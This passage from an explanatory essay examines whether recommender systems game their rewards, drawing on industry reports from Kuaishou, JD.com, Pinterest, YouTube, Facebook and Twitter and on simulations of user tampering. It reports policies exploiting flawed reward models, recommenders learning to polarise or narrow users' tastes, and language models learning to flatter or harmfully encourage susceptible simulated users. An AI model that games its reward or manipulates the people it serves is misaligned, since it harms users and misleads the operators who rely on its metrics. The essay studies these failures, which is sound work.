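The report's tests partly support this. When the engineers trained with the new reward on videos that the older recommender had chosen, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05 per cent, but views fell by 0.90 per cent and comments by 4.98 per cent. When they added videos that OneRec itself had chosen, views rose by 0.72 per cent instead and comments by 6.39 per cent. Training the policy on people's responses to its own choices does seem to help a great deal. But the first test also used real feedback, so feedback alone had not prevented the falls in views and comments.

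Kuaishou's comparison of the two kinds of reward gives little evidence that reward hacking had been doing much harm. Relative to the first OneRec, the new model increased stay time on the main app by 0.269 per cent when trained on the reward model and by 0.299 per cent when trained on user feedback. That difference is well within the margin Kuaishou treats as noise. Comments rose by 15.5 per cent with the reward model and by 0.9 per cent with user feedback. The engineers think each reward improves the measures it includes, since the reward model blends several objectives while the feedback reward consists mainly of watch time. If the first policy had been exploiting errors in its reward model, training on user feedback should have had a larger advantage.

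Kuaishou's other main measure, a seven-day measure of whether users return, is the closest either report comes to an independent check. The version of the first OneRec that also used the reward model to choose among its outputs raised this measure by 0.05 per cent on the main app and 0.08 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. OneRec-V2 added a further 0.069 and 0.034 per cent. Kuaishou counts 0.01 per cent as significant, so by the company's own standards the gains are real and count against any serious failure of the reward. Each test lasted only a week, though. The second report also says that its reward links short-term to long-term value through hand-written rules, and that the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly.

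A more worrying result is that views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on Kuaishou Lite in a separate group where OneRec-V2 handled every request. Recommendations in that group also became more tightly clustered. The first report had listed the delivery of new videos among the platform's needs, so the fall is a shortfall in one of Kuaishou's own goals rather than a side effect on something outside them. The cause is unclear, because OneRec-V2 changed the model's architecture as well as its reward, and a system that learns from past viewing may neglect new videos because it has little data on them. Stay time in the same group rose by 0.41 and 0.96 per cent respectively, so a company that tracked only this headline measure would have considered the results a success.

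### JD.com: higher scores, no more clicks

JD.com's recommenders also generate item codes, and the evidence of reward hacking during training is stronger there. In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a policy produced codes for real products that scored reasonably well but were unrelated to the shopper's interests. They added a gate that cancels the reward for any product below a minimum relevance.

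The engineers measured quality by hit rate, the share of test cases in which the model's suggestions included the product the user actually chose. Training without the gate raised the average reward of the top suggestion from 0.1027 to 0.1045, but the hit rate for 50 suggestions fell from 71.9 to 69.8 per cent. The same training method with the gate raised the hit rate to 72.5 per cent and the reward to 0.1177. If the ungated policy had found an effective exploit, it should have earned the higher reward, so it may instead have got stuck on a poor solution during training. Either way, the engineers caught the problem before launch. In a month of live testing, a refined version with the gate increased clicks by 9.5 per cent and transactions by 8.7 per cent over the existing system, against 8.5 and 7.3 per cent for the model without reinforcement learning.

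Several of the same engineers examined a failure of this kind more closely in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their reward model was a production ranker that predicts clicks. Training on that reward alone raised the predicted click score for ten suggestions from 0.198 to 0.216, but the hit rate fell from 11.01 to 10.39 per cent and the share of invalid codes rose from 0.08 to 0.89 per cent.

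Adding ordinary training on users' real choices produced a milder result, and JD.com then tried the resulting model on its customers. The predicted click score rose to 0.239, about a fifth above its starting value, while the hit rate stayed level at 11.06 per cent. In a live test in the first half of March, product page views rose by 0.09 per cent and the click-through rate fell by 0.09 per cent, but neither change was significant. As with OneRec, the proxy rose without a matching rise in what it was meant to predict, though the test detected no harm to shoppers.

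This study stands out for its evidence on cause. Xu and colleagues took the product each user chose next and checked whether the reward model would move it up or down a list of generated candidates. On average, the model moved the right product up by about half a place in lists of 50, but down by about a quarter of a place in lists of 128. A ranker learns from products that shoppers have seen, so a wider search turns up more products unlike those it was trained on. They also report that simply enlarging the reinforcement learning dataset made the hit rate drop sharply as the policy exploited flaws in the reward model. They don't say how large the drop was, but a shortfall that grows with optimisation is the pattern expected from reward hacking.

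To remedy this, they applied the reward only where the policy was uncertain and the reward model clearly distinguished the right product from irrelevant ones. This version had a hit rate of 11.63 per cent at the end of training. In a live test in late March, it raised page views by 0.43 per cent, a significant gain. The two live tests can't be compared directly because they ran in different weeks against different controls.

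### The part of a reward that ignores the user

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports the same split between reward and accuracy in academic experiments on public shopping data. Rewards based on similarity of meaning, or on another recommender's scores, kept rising while accuracy declined. A reward based on whether the model named the item the user chose was robust to this problem.

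Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the part of the reward that the recommender was gaming. Their reward came from collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from the behaviour of people with similar histories. They trained a small language model on these scores using Amazon's beauty products. Across 15,750 test users, the number of different products it ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy hardly changed, with the share of users who had the right product in their top ten falling from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent.

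The scoring model was not itself so narrow. When it ranked the catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first. To find what went wrong in training, Li and colleagues split the score r for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i).

Here m(i) is the item's average score over many users, and e(u, i) is how far this user's score departs from that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5 and a niche one averages 2, and one user's scores for them are 4.5 and 4. The full reward is higher for the popular shampoo, but e(u, i) is higher for the niche one, at +2 compared with −0.5.

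Training on the average part of the reward alone left only 32 different products in first place, compared with 1,830 when training on the user's part alone. Random rewards left the count almost unchanged at 1,313, so reinforcement learning by itself did not cause the drop. Doubling the weight of the average part cut the count from 837 to 358. A policy can evidently gain reward by recommending products that score well with everybody, which is easier than working out what one person wants.

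Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on what the operator wants. For beauty products, overall accuracy held up, so a shop that cared only about accuracy would have lost little. On a second dataset, of sports goods, the count fell from 840 to 169 and accuracy fell from 4.73 to 4.18 per cent, so the policy failed even by that standard. Subtracting each item's average from the reward restored much of the variety but slightly reduced accuracy on the beauty data. These tests were run offline on past purchases, so no shoppers saw the narrower recommendations.

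### Policies whose gains carried over

A recommender trained on a learned reward does not always game it. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a video recommender at Pinterest entirely against simulated users. An existing prediction model simulated the users, and the reward was its estimate of how likely a user was to save the video. The gains held up in a live test on 40 million users, even though the recommender could have learned to exploit the simulator. Saves rose by 3.69 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent in simulation, and views of ten seconds or more rose by 15.81 per cent. The engineers saw no change in their measures of diversity and fairness.

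The policy had fewer ways to go wrong than OneRec. It started from the production model's weights, and in the live test it chose only among candidates that a separate system had already retrieved, so it couldn't recommend videos that its reward model had no data on. Kuaishou's live-streaming service tried a different restraint. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes using the reward to steer recommendations as the model generates them, without retraining it, and penalising departures from what the model would otherwise propose. Over two weeks, the click-through rate rose by 0.392 per cent and watch time by 0.689 per cent.

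In Pinterest's ad system, a reward can work as designed and still leave people worse off. Yang and colleagues ran live tests of their agent, which sets the weights in ad ranking, using different definitions of its reward.

| Reward | Revenue | Click-through rate | Long clicks | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and user value, adjusted to the type of ad | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
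| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks and long clicks, weighted alike for all ads | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The revenue-only agent brought in slightly more revenue but produced noticeably worse results for users and for advertisers seeking sales. It raised the revenue it was rewarded for, so it had not exploited a flaw in its reward. The third reward had a similar problem with ads whose buyers pay to have them displayed. Clicks on those ads rose by 15.87 per cent, but Pinterest displayed them 2.41 per cent less often. The engineers removed the user-value terms from the reward for these ads and scaled up the revenue term, after which displays rose by 0.33 per cent and most of the extra clicks disappeared.

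## Does ranking by engagement fail the users it is meant to serve?

Engagement is a proxy only if a company wants more from its feed than engagement. YouTube and Facebook have both said they do, and both have changed what they optimise as a result. Those changes are useful evidence because a gap between proxy and goal is hard to see in a working feed and easier to see when a company replaces its proxy.

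### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and surveys

Until 2012 YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to drive views. In a post that year explaining the change, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching. A 2021 account by YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The title and thumbnail promise footage, but the video shows a fan talking in a bedroom. The viewer gives up and clicks on another video, which is no better. Both clicks counted in the videos' favour, even though neither video gave the viewer what they wanted.

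On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, according to Business Insider. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommender, recalled something close to panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was climbing. By May the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. YouTube described its test results as "less clicking, more watching" when it extended the principle to search.

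The click era comes close to meeting the four tests. YouTube wanted people to find videos worth watching, but its ranking favoured videos that people abandoned, and a count of clicks doesn't capture that failure. However, the 20 per cent fall overstates the number of wasted clicks, because someone who watches a video to the end has less time to click on others. YouTube also didn't publish how clicks and abandoned videos had changed in the years before the switch, so it is unclear whether the recommender had been finding more and more misleading videos as it improved, or whether creators' clickbait had done well from the start.

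Watch time also had problems. In 2012 YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said that it also gave the company's partners more chances to earn money. By 2021 YouTube no longer assumed that longer viewing meant happier viewers. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and YouTube checks the predictions against some real answers it has held back.

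YouTube's discovery director made a similar point in September 2026. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes him as saying "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He described a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never arrives.

YouTube doesn't rank videos by satisfaction alone either. Some people may, according to the 2021 account, be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend them. It demotes videos that its human evaluators, or models trained on their judgments, class as borderline. After this began in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent. YouTube's intended goal therefore includes something that viewers' behaviour and ratings don't measure.

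### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, giving more weight to posts likely to start exchanges between people. Much of the public evidence on the results comes from leaked internal documents. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) bring many of these findings together in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Their paper grew out of a workshop whose participants represented seven large platforms.

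Facebook withheld the change from some users to compare them with everyone else. In one comparison in 2018, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. According to a 2019 document, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance, and on whether it showed people who were important to the user were insignificant or barely significant, even in large samples. The question about important people is closest to the stated aim, so the lack of a clear improvement there matters most.

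This looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, but such experiments would miss some harms. If publishers respond to a new ranking by writing more provocative posts, people still on the old ranking see those posts too, so the comparison shows no difference. Ranking changes also have very little effect on broad measures such as well-being. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which only very large samples can detect.

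Facebook's studies of individual posts were less reassuring. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. Another, from 2020, looked at the posts with the greatest reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent. Users were less likely to judge these posts "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to judge them "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook found that angry reactions were associated with more resharing than sad, loving or surprised ones.

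However, correlations among posts that people actually saw can mislead. If a feed includes some posts because they are engaging and others because they are good, the unengaging posts in it will mostly be good. Quality and engagement will then appear negatively correlated in the feed even if they are unrelated among posts in general. YouTube says that most viewers don't want borderline videos and that it has seen no evidence that these videos are more engaging on average. Both companies may be right about their own products. Participants in the workshop thought the conflict between quality and engagement was especially strong for sharing, and for political and health content.

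In 2021, Facebook partly reversed course by removing all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also reported ranking political and health content differently. This suggests that staff believed engagement had stopped being a good proxy for the goal on these subjects. It is harder to say whether the 2018 weights caused the problem. None of the findings that Cunningham and colleagues collect comes from an experiment showing that the 2018 change made poor political posts more common or that the reversal made them rarer.

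### An audit of Twitter's timeline

Outsiders can ask a platform's users about its rankings, even though they can't change the weights. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's engagement-ranked timeline would have shown, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

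The results are differences between the engagement-ranked timeline and the chronological one, expressed in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological timeline. This standard deviation measures how much the ratings of those tweets ordinarily vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
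| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-ranked timeline also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side (both +0.24). The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms select rankings that bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

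Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those the algorithm chose, which is some evidence against the claim that engagement ranking gives users things they don't want. For political tweets, the preference was reversed. The ranked timeline also keeps people on the platform longer, so for politics, engagement and users' stated preferences moved in opposite directions.

The audit falls short of showing reward hacking. It doesn't show that Twitter had adopted the goal of giving users what they say they want, though that would be a sensible goal for a platform. The researchers also couldn't vary the strength of the optimisation to see whether users' dislike grew with it. Their participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and more of them were Democrats (56 per cent against 43). Rating twenty tweets in a row is also unlike ordinary scrolling. The pattern was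 similar, however, when the researchers used the language model GPT-4 instead of the participants to judge the tweets' emotions and politics.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the best ten of each person's twenty or so. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Similarly, attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built this way could show people mostly tweets from those who agree with them.

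When two tweets had the same score, the researchers favoured the one without hostility to the other political side instead of choosing at random. This small change seemed to help, greatly reducing hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the exercise can't show what a platform could do with its full supply. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents.

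### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a bedtime campaign as a randomised experiment. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups.

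Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus b to the ranking score of the reminder videos for treated users:

Score = f(user, video, context) + b.

Here f is the usual ranking score. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in the user's feed, so each person received at most one boosted video. Many treated users never opened the app at that hour, and for others the bonus was too small to bring a reminder into the feed. A reminder reached 18.5 per cent of the treatment group, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group.

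Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93 per cent and total use by 13.5 per cent among the people the bonus reached. After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

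Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. Suppose the recommender underestimates how much a user likes videos of celebrities. It shows few of them, so the user has few chances to react, and the occasional reaction is too weak a signal to change the policy. This is another case of the selective labels problem. The bonus then puts a celebrity video in the user's feed, and the user keeps watching. The recommender's next update uses that reaction, and the user continues to get more videos of related kinds after the bonus ends.

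To check this account, the researchers looked at what the recommender offered afterwards. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group and the share of anime 2.5 per cent higher, while the share of cars was 1.8 per cent lower and that of books 2.4 per cent lower. Across 38 categories, those that gained most tended to be the ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the experiment. Users also played a larger fraction of the videos they were offered, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the recommender had changed what it offered, and that the celebrities had not simply advertised their kind of content. Viewing of live streams, which the bonus did not affect, stayed the same.

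The increase is well established because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, less than the share of games or anime, which is odd if the recommender had learned that users liked celebrities. If the explanation were right, users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content should also have responded most. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may also have made people fonder of the platform in general.

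The campaign failed at its public aim. If the researchers are right about the cause, the recommender used data from a campaign against late-night viewing to increase late-night viewing. The recommender's score did not include a measure of sleep, so the recommender did not game one. The platform had two aims and gave its optimiser only one of them, so this is a case of a wrong target. The study does not show that users were worse off, because it did not measure how much they slept or whether they were glad to have found the videos.

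### What happens when platforms change the objective

Switching a feed from ranking by engagement to ranking by user satisfaction can test whether the old ranking failed users. If the feed had been gaining engagement by making users less satisfied, the switch should raise satisfaction and reduce engagement somewhat, much as YouTube lost views when it switched to ranking by watch time. If both satisfaction and engagement rise, a more likely explanation is that the old feed predicted people's tastes poorly.

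Kuaishou and Meta have both published recent tests of using viewers' survey answers to rank videos. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and fewer than 2 per cent of people respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Kuaishou's engineers gave these answers a separate set of parameters in the ranking model to keep billions of clicks and watch times from outweighing them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system, which asks people how well a video matches their interests and then ranks videos higher or lower according to the predicted answer.

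| Change in live tests | Kuaishou, first setting | Kuaishou, second setting | Facebook Reels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers or high ratings | +0.93% | +0.53% | +5.4% |
| Dissatisfied answers or low ratings | −0.65% | −1.13% | −6.84% |
| Engagement | Watch time +0.56% | Watch time +0.46% | Total engagement +5.2% |

In every column, people gave better ratings and also used the product more. That is hard to reconcile with a feed that had been sacrificing satisfaction for engagement on a large scale. It suggests that the survey answers contained information about people's tastes that the old models lacked. Meta reports that its earlier rules for identifying a user's interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, so fewer than half of the videos they marked as a match did match those interests by the user's own account. Precision rose to 63.2 per cent with the survey model.

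One weakness of these results, which Goodhart's law would predict, is that survey answers stop being an independent measure of success once a ranking model has trained on them. Kuaishou also surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half the video, so those who skip at once never see the question. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a correction for bias in satisfaction labels. Adding it to the questionnaire-trained model raised engagement and retention further in another seven-day test, which suggests the first model had not learned everything it could from the data.

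Complaints are a more independent check. For *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, then added the predicted answer to the ranking of videos. Over 14 days, reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and uses of the "not interested" button by 2.6 per cent. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, which was only just statistically significant, so there was again no sign of a trade-off between reducing complaints and keeping people engaged.

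Longer experiments with quality signals found that demoting low-quality content reduced use at first but increased it later. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality posts. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's within three months.

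These two experiments are among the best evidence that ranking by engagement can defeat its own purpose. In a launch test of the usual one or two weeks, both companies would have favoured the feed that later did worse. Facebook's experiment comes close to meeting all four tests. The company wanted people to keep using the product, short-term activity rose, long-term activity fell, and users were assigned at random, so the ranking can be identified as the cause. The experiment differs from the boat race in that Facebook had already added the penalties for most users and publishers were supplying the clickbait. It also measured the loss in Facebook's long-term traffic, which need not match what is good for its users.

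Removing engagement from the ranking doesn't clearly help people either. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. But the ranked feeds also used quality signals, so the result doesn't show that ranking by engagement kept that share lower.

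### Are survey answers any truer than behaviour?

Much of the case against engagement ranking relies on what people say in surveys, which economists call "stated preferences". An economist might reply that people's choices, or "revealed preferences", are better evidence. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches celebrity gossip may be giving the answer that sounds more respectable.

Surveys that ask users about their feeds have serious problems. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, most answers are fours and fives. One platform at a workshop said its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook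 employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Stated preferences are sometimes no more high-minded than clicks. In the Twitter audit, users' stated preferences favoured their own political side. But earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

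Behaviour depends on circumstances just as much as survey answers do. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Both figures come from an internal document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, and they can't both be accurate measures of how many people prefer to see likes. For the same reason, the fact that at most a tenth of Twitter's users opt out of the ranked timeline is weak evidence that the rest prefer it. YouTube also found that clicks reflect what people expect of a video before they watch it.

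Ranking by engagement can also fail users when they know exactly what they want and always choose it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model in which a platform offers two items at a time. Everyone gets some value from popular items, while a fraction p of users love niche items and the rest mildly dislike them. Engagement measures whether a user picks an item, but not how much they enjoy it. If p is small enough, the platform therefore maximises engagement by never showing niche items, even to the users who would love them.

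A different policy starts by pairing one popular item with one niche item, and goes back to popular items only for users who don't take to the niche ones. With a platform that plans well ahead, this raises users' total enjoyment by 53 per cent and reduces engagement by 0.12 per cent. With a platform that cares only about the present, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent. The benefit is this large because of the model's assumption that the fewer people love niche items, the more each of those people enjoys them. If one user in a hundred loves them, a niche item is worth 99 to that user and a popular one is worth 1. Real tastes are unlikely to be so extreme, but the model shows that a gap between engagement and enjoyment can arise without weakness of will.

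Comparing surveys with behaviour does not easily settle the matter, as Bakhshi and colleagues' data show. They tested whether three survey questions helped predict if someone would come back the next day. The question about returning raised accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched the viewer's interests, made no significant difference. Those answers may be mostly noise. Or people may return to an app whether or not they think it is worth their time, in which case the next day's visit is the poorer measure of value. If a company chooses its survey question for how well it predicts return visits, the answers will agree with its engagement figures and no longer be an independent check on them.

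Evidence that compares what users did at first with what they did later is least affected by this dispute. Viewers clicked on videos and then abandoned them, and users who saw more clickbait were more active for a month but less active after two years. There is no comparable long-run record for political posts on Twitter, and the case against how Twitter ranks them rests on what 806 people said they wanted to see.

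## Do recommenders learn to change their users?

The strongest claim about feeds is that a system rewarded for engagement over time will make its users more predictable or easier to engage. It is easier to recommend things to someone who reliably watches anything on one theme than to someone with varied and shifting tastes, so a recommender rewarded over months could gain by narrowing people's tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in 2019, as Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) recount in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Satisfaction surveys might not reveal the problem, because people whose tastes have changed may be happy with what they now see.

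### Why the time horizon matters

Suppose a feed shows a user one video a day for two days. The user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a video of a celebrity quarrel. Seeing a cookery video doesn't change these chances, but seeing a quarrel raises the chance of clicking on the next one to 80 per cent.

| Day 1, day 2 | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total |
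|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cookery, quarrel | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Quarrel, cookery | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Quarrel, quarrel | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A feed that ranks by the next click shows cookery on both days, because 0.5 beats 0.4 each time. A feed rewarded for the two-day total does better to show quarrels, since it gives up 0.1 clicks on the first day and gains 0.3 on the second. In reinforcement learning, a number called the discount factor, γ, sets how much a future reward counts now. Quarrels win in this example when

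0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ,

which means whenever γ is above one third. Ranking by the next click amounts to setting γ at zero.

Training a model to predict clicks doesn't give it an incentive to make users more predictable. A user with an 80 per cent chance of clicking is easier to predict than one with a 50 per cent chance, but the training algorithm corrects each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward the model for how earlier recommendations changed the user.

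A feed can still change people when it has no incentive to, so evidence that it changed someone is not evidence that it learned to do so. If the user had started with a 55 per cent chance of clicking on quarrels, the next-click ranking would have shown a quarrel immediately and changed the user's tastes by accident.

### What simulated recommenders learned

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training a system only on immediate reward reliably keeps it from changing its own future data. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lowered its immediate reward by half a point but added a full point to its reward at the next step. An agent trained this way should learn to avoid that action, and with ordinary training the agents did.

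The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to take the action that lowered their immediate reward, although each agent's training still counted only that reward. Q-learning, another standard method, could fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent took the action 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it credited the action with points that the previous choice had earned.

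Repeated A/B testing resembles this outer loop. Each group of users stays with one version of the feed, so a version that changes its users in the first week can benefit from that change in the second. If staff keep whichever version has the more active users at the end, they may select for such changes without knowing it, even when every version ranks only by the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects on it. That largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

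The news simulation assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people return more often when the top article interests them. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user. The rules guaranteed that users would change, so the simulation shows that stronger selection can increase the change, but it doesn't show that real readers respond this way.

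Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender influencing people's preferences to get more reward. Under their strict test, a recommender exploits user tampering if it behaves differently from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, an algorithm recommended 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources and was rewarded for clicks. It learned from five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on anything else. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

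In roughly the first quarter of each sequence, the algorithm identified which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it got clicks by showing articles that the user now liked more than before. Opposing articles did not polarise centrist users, and the algorithm showed them the articles they already preferred. This contrast is good evidence that the algorithm showed opposing articles because doing so increased later clicks, since it did not use this strategy on users for whom it would have gained no clicks.

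The tampering strategy did not earn much elsewhere either. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Training still produced the tampering strategy each time the researchers repeated it. The strategy depends entirely on the assumption that opposing views polarise people, which the researchers based on field research but greatly simplified. If opposing articles had no such effect, showing them would only lose clicks.

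Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented tastes as directions on a circle and assumed that people drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

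The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
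| Long-horizon, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalised version's high scores in the last two columns are less informative because its training rewarded those scores directly.

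Scores like these can measure a shortfall that users can no longer report, but they can't show that a change in taste is bad. Someone who discovers chess through a feed and comes to love it would also score poorly by their initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

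A system can also increase its reward by finding people who are already susceptible, without having to change anyone's preferences. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models on satisfaction scores from simulated users, half of whom responded well to flattery or short-sighted advice. Some models learned to give those users harmful encouragement while advising the others properly. A feed that sorts people by susceptibility could likewise increase viewing of extreme videos without making anyone more extreme.

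### YouTube and extreme videos

A real feed has learned to change its users only if it changes their attitudes or tastes, the change raises engagement, and the system selected the change because it raised engagement. Field studies mostly address the first condition. Many are about political extremism on YouTube, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

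Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, using a browser extension that recorded what people watched and what YouTube recommended. The researchers used expert lists to identify extremist channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views more respectably. They counted a "rabbit hole" only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme category of channel without already subscribing to any channel in that category.

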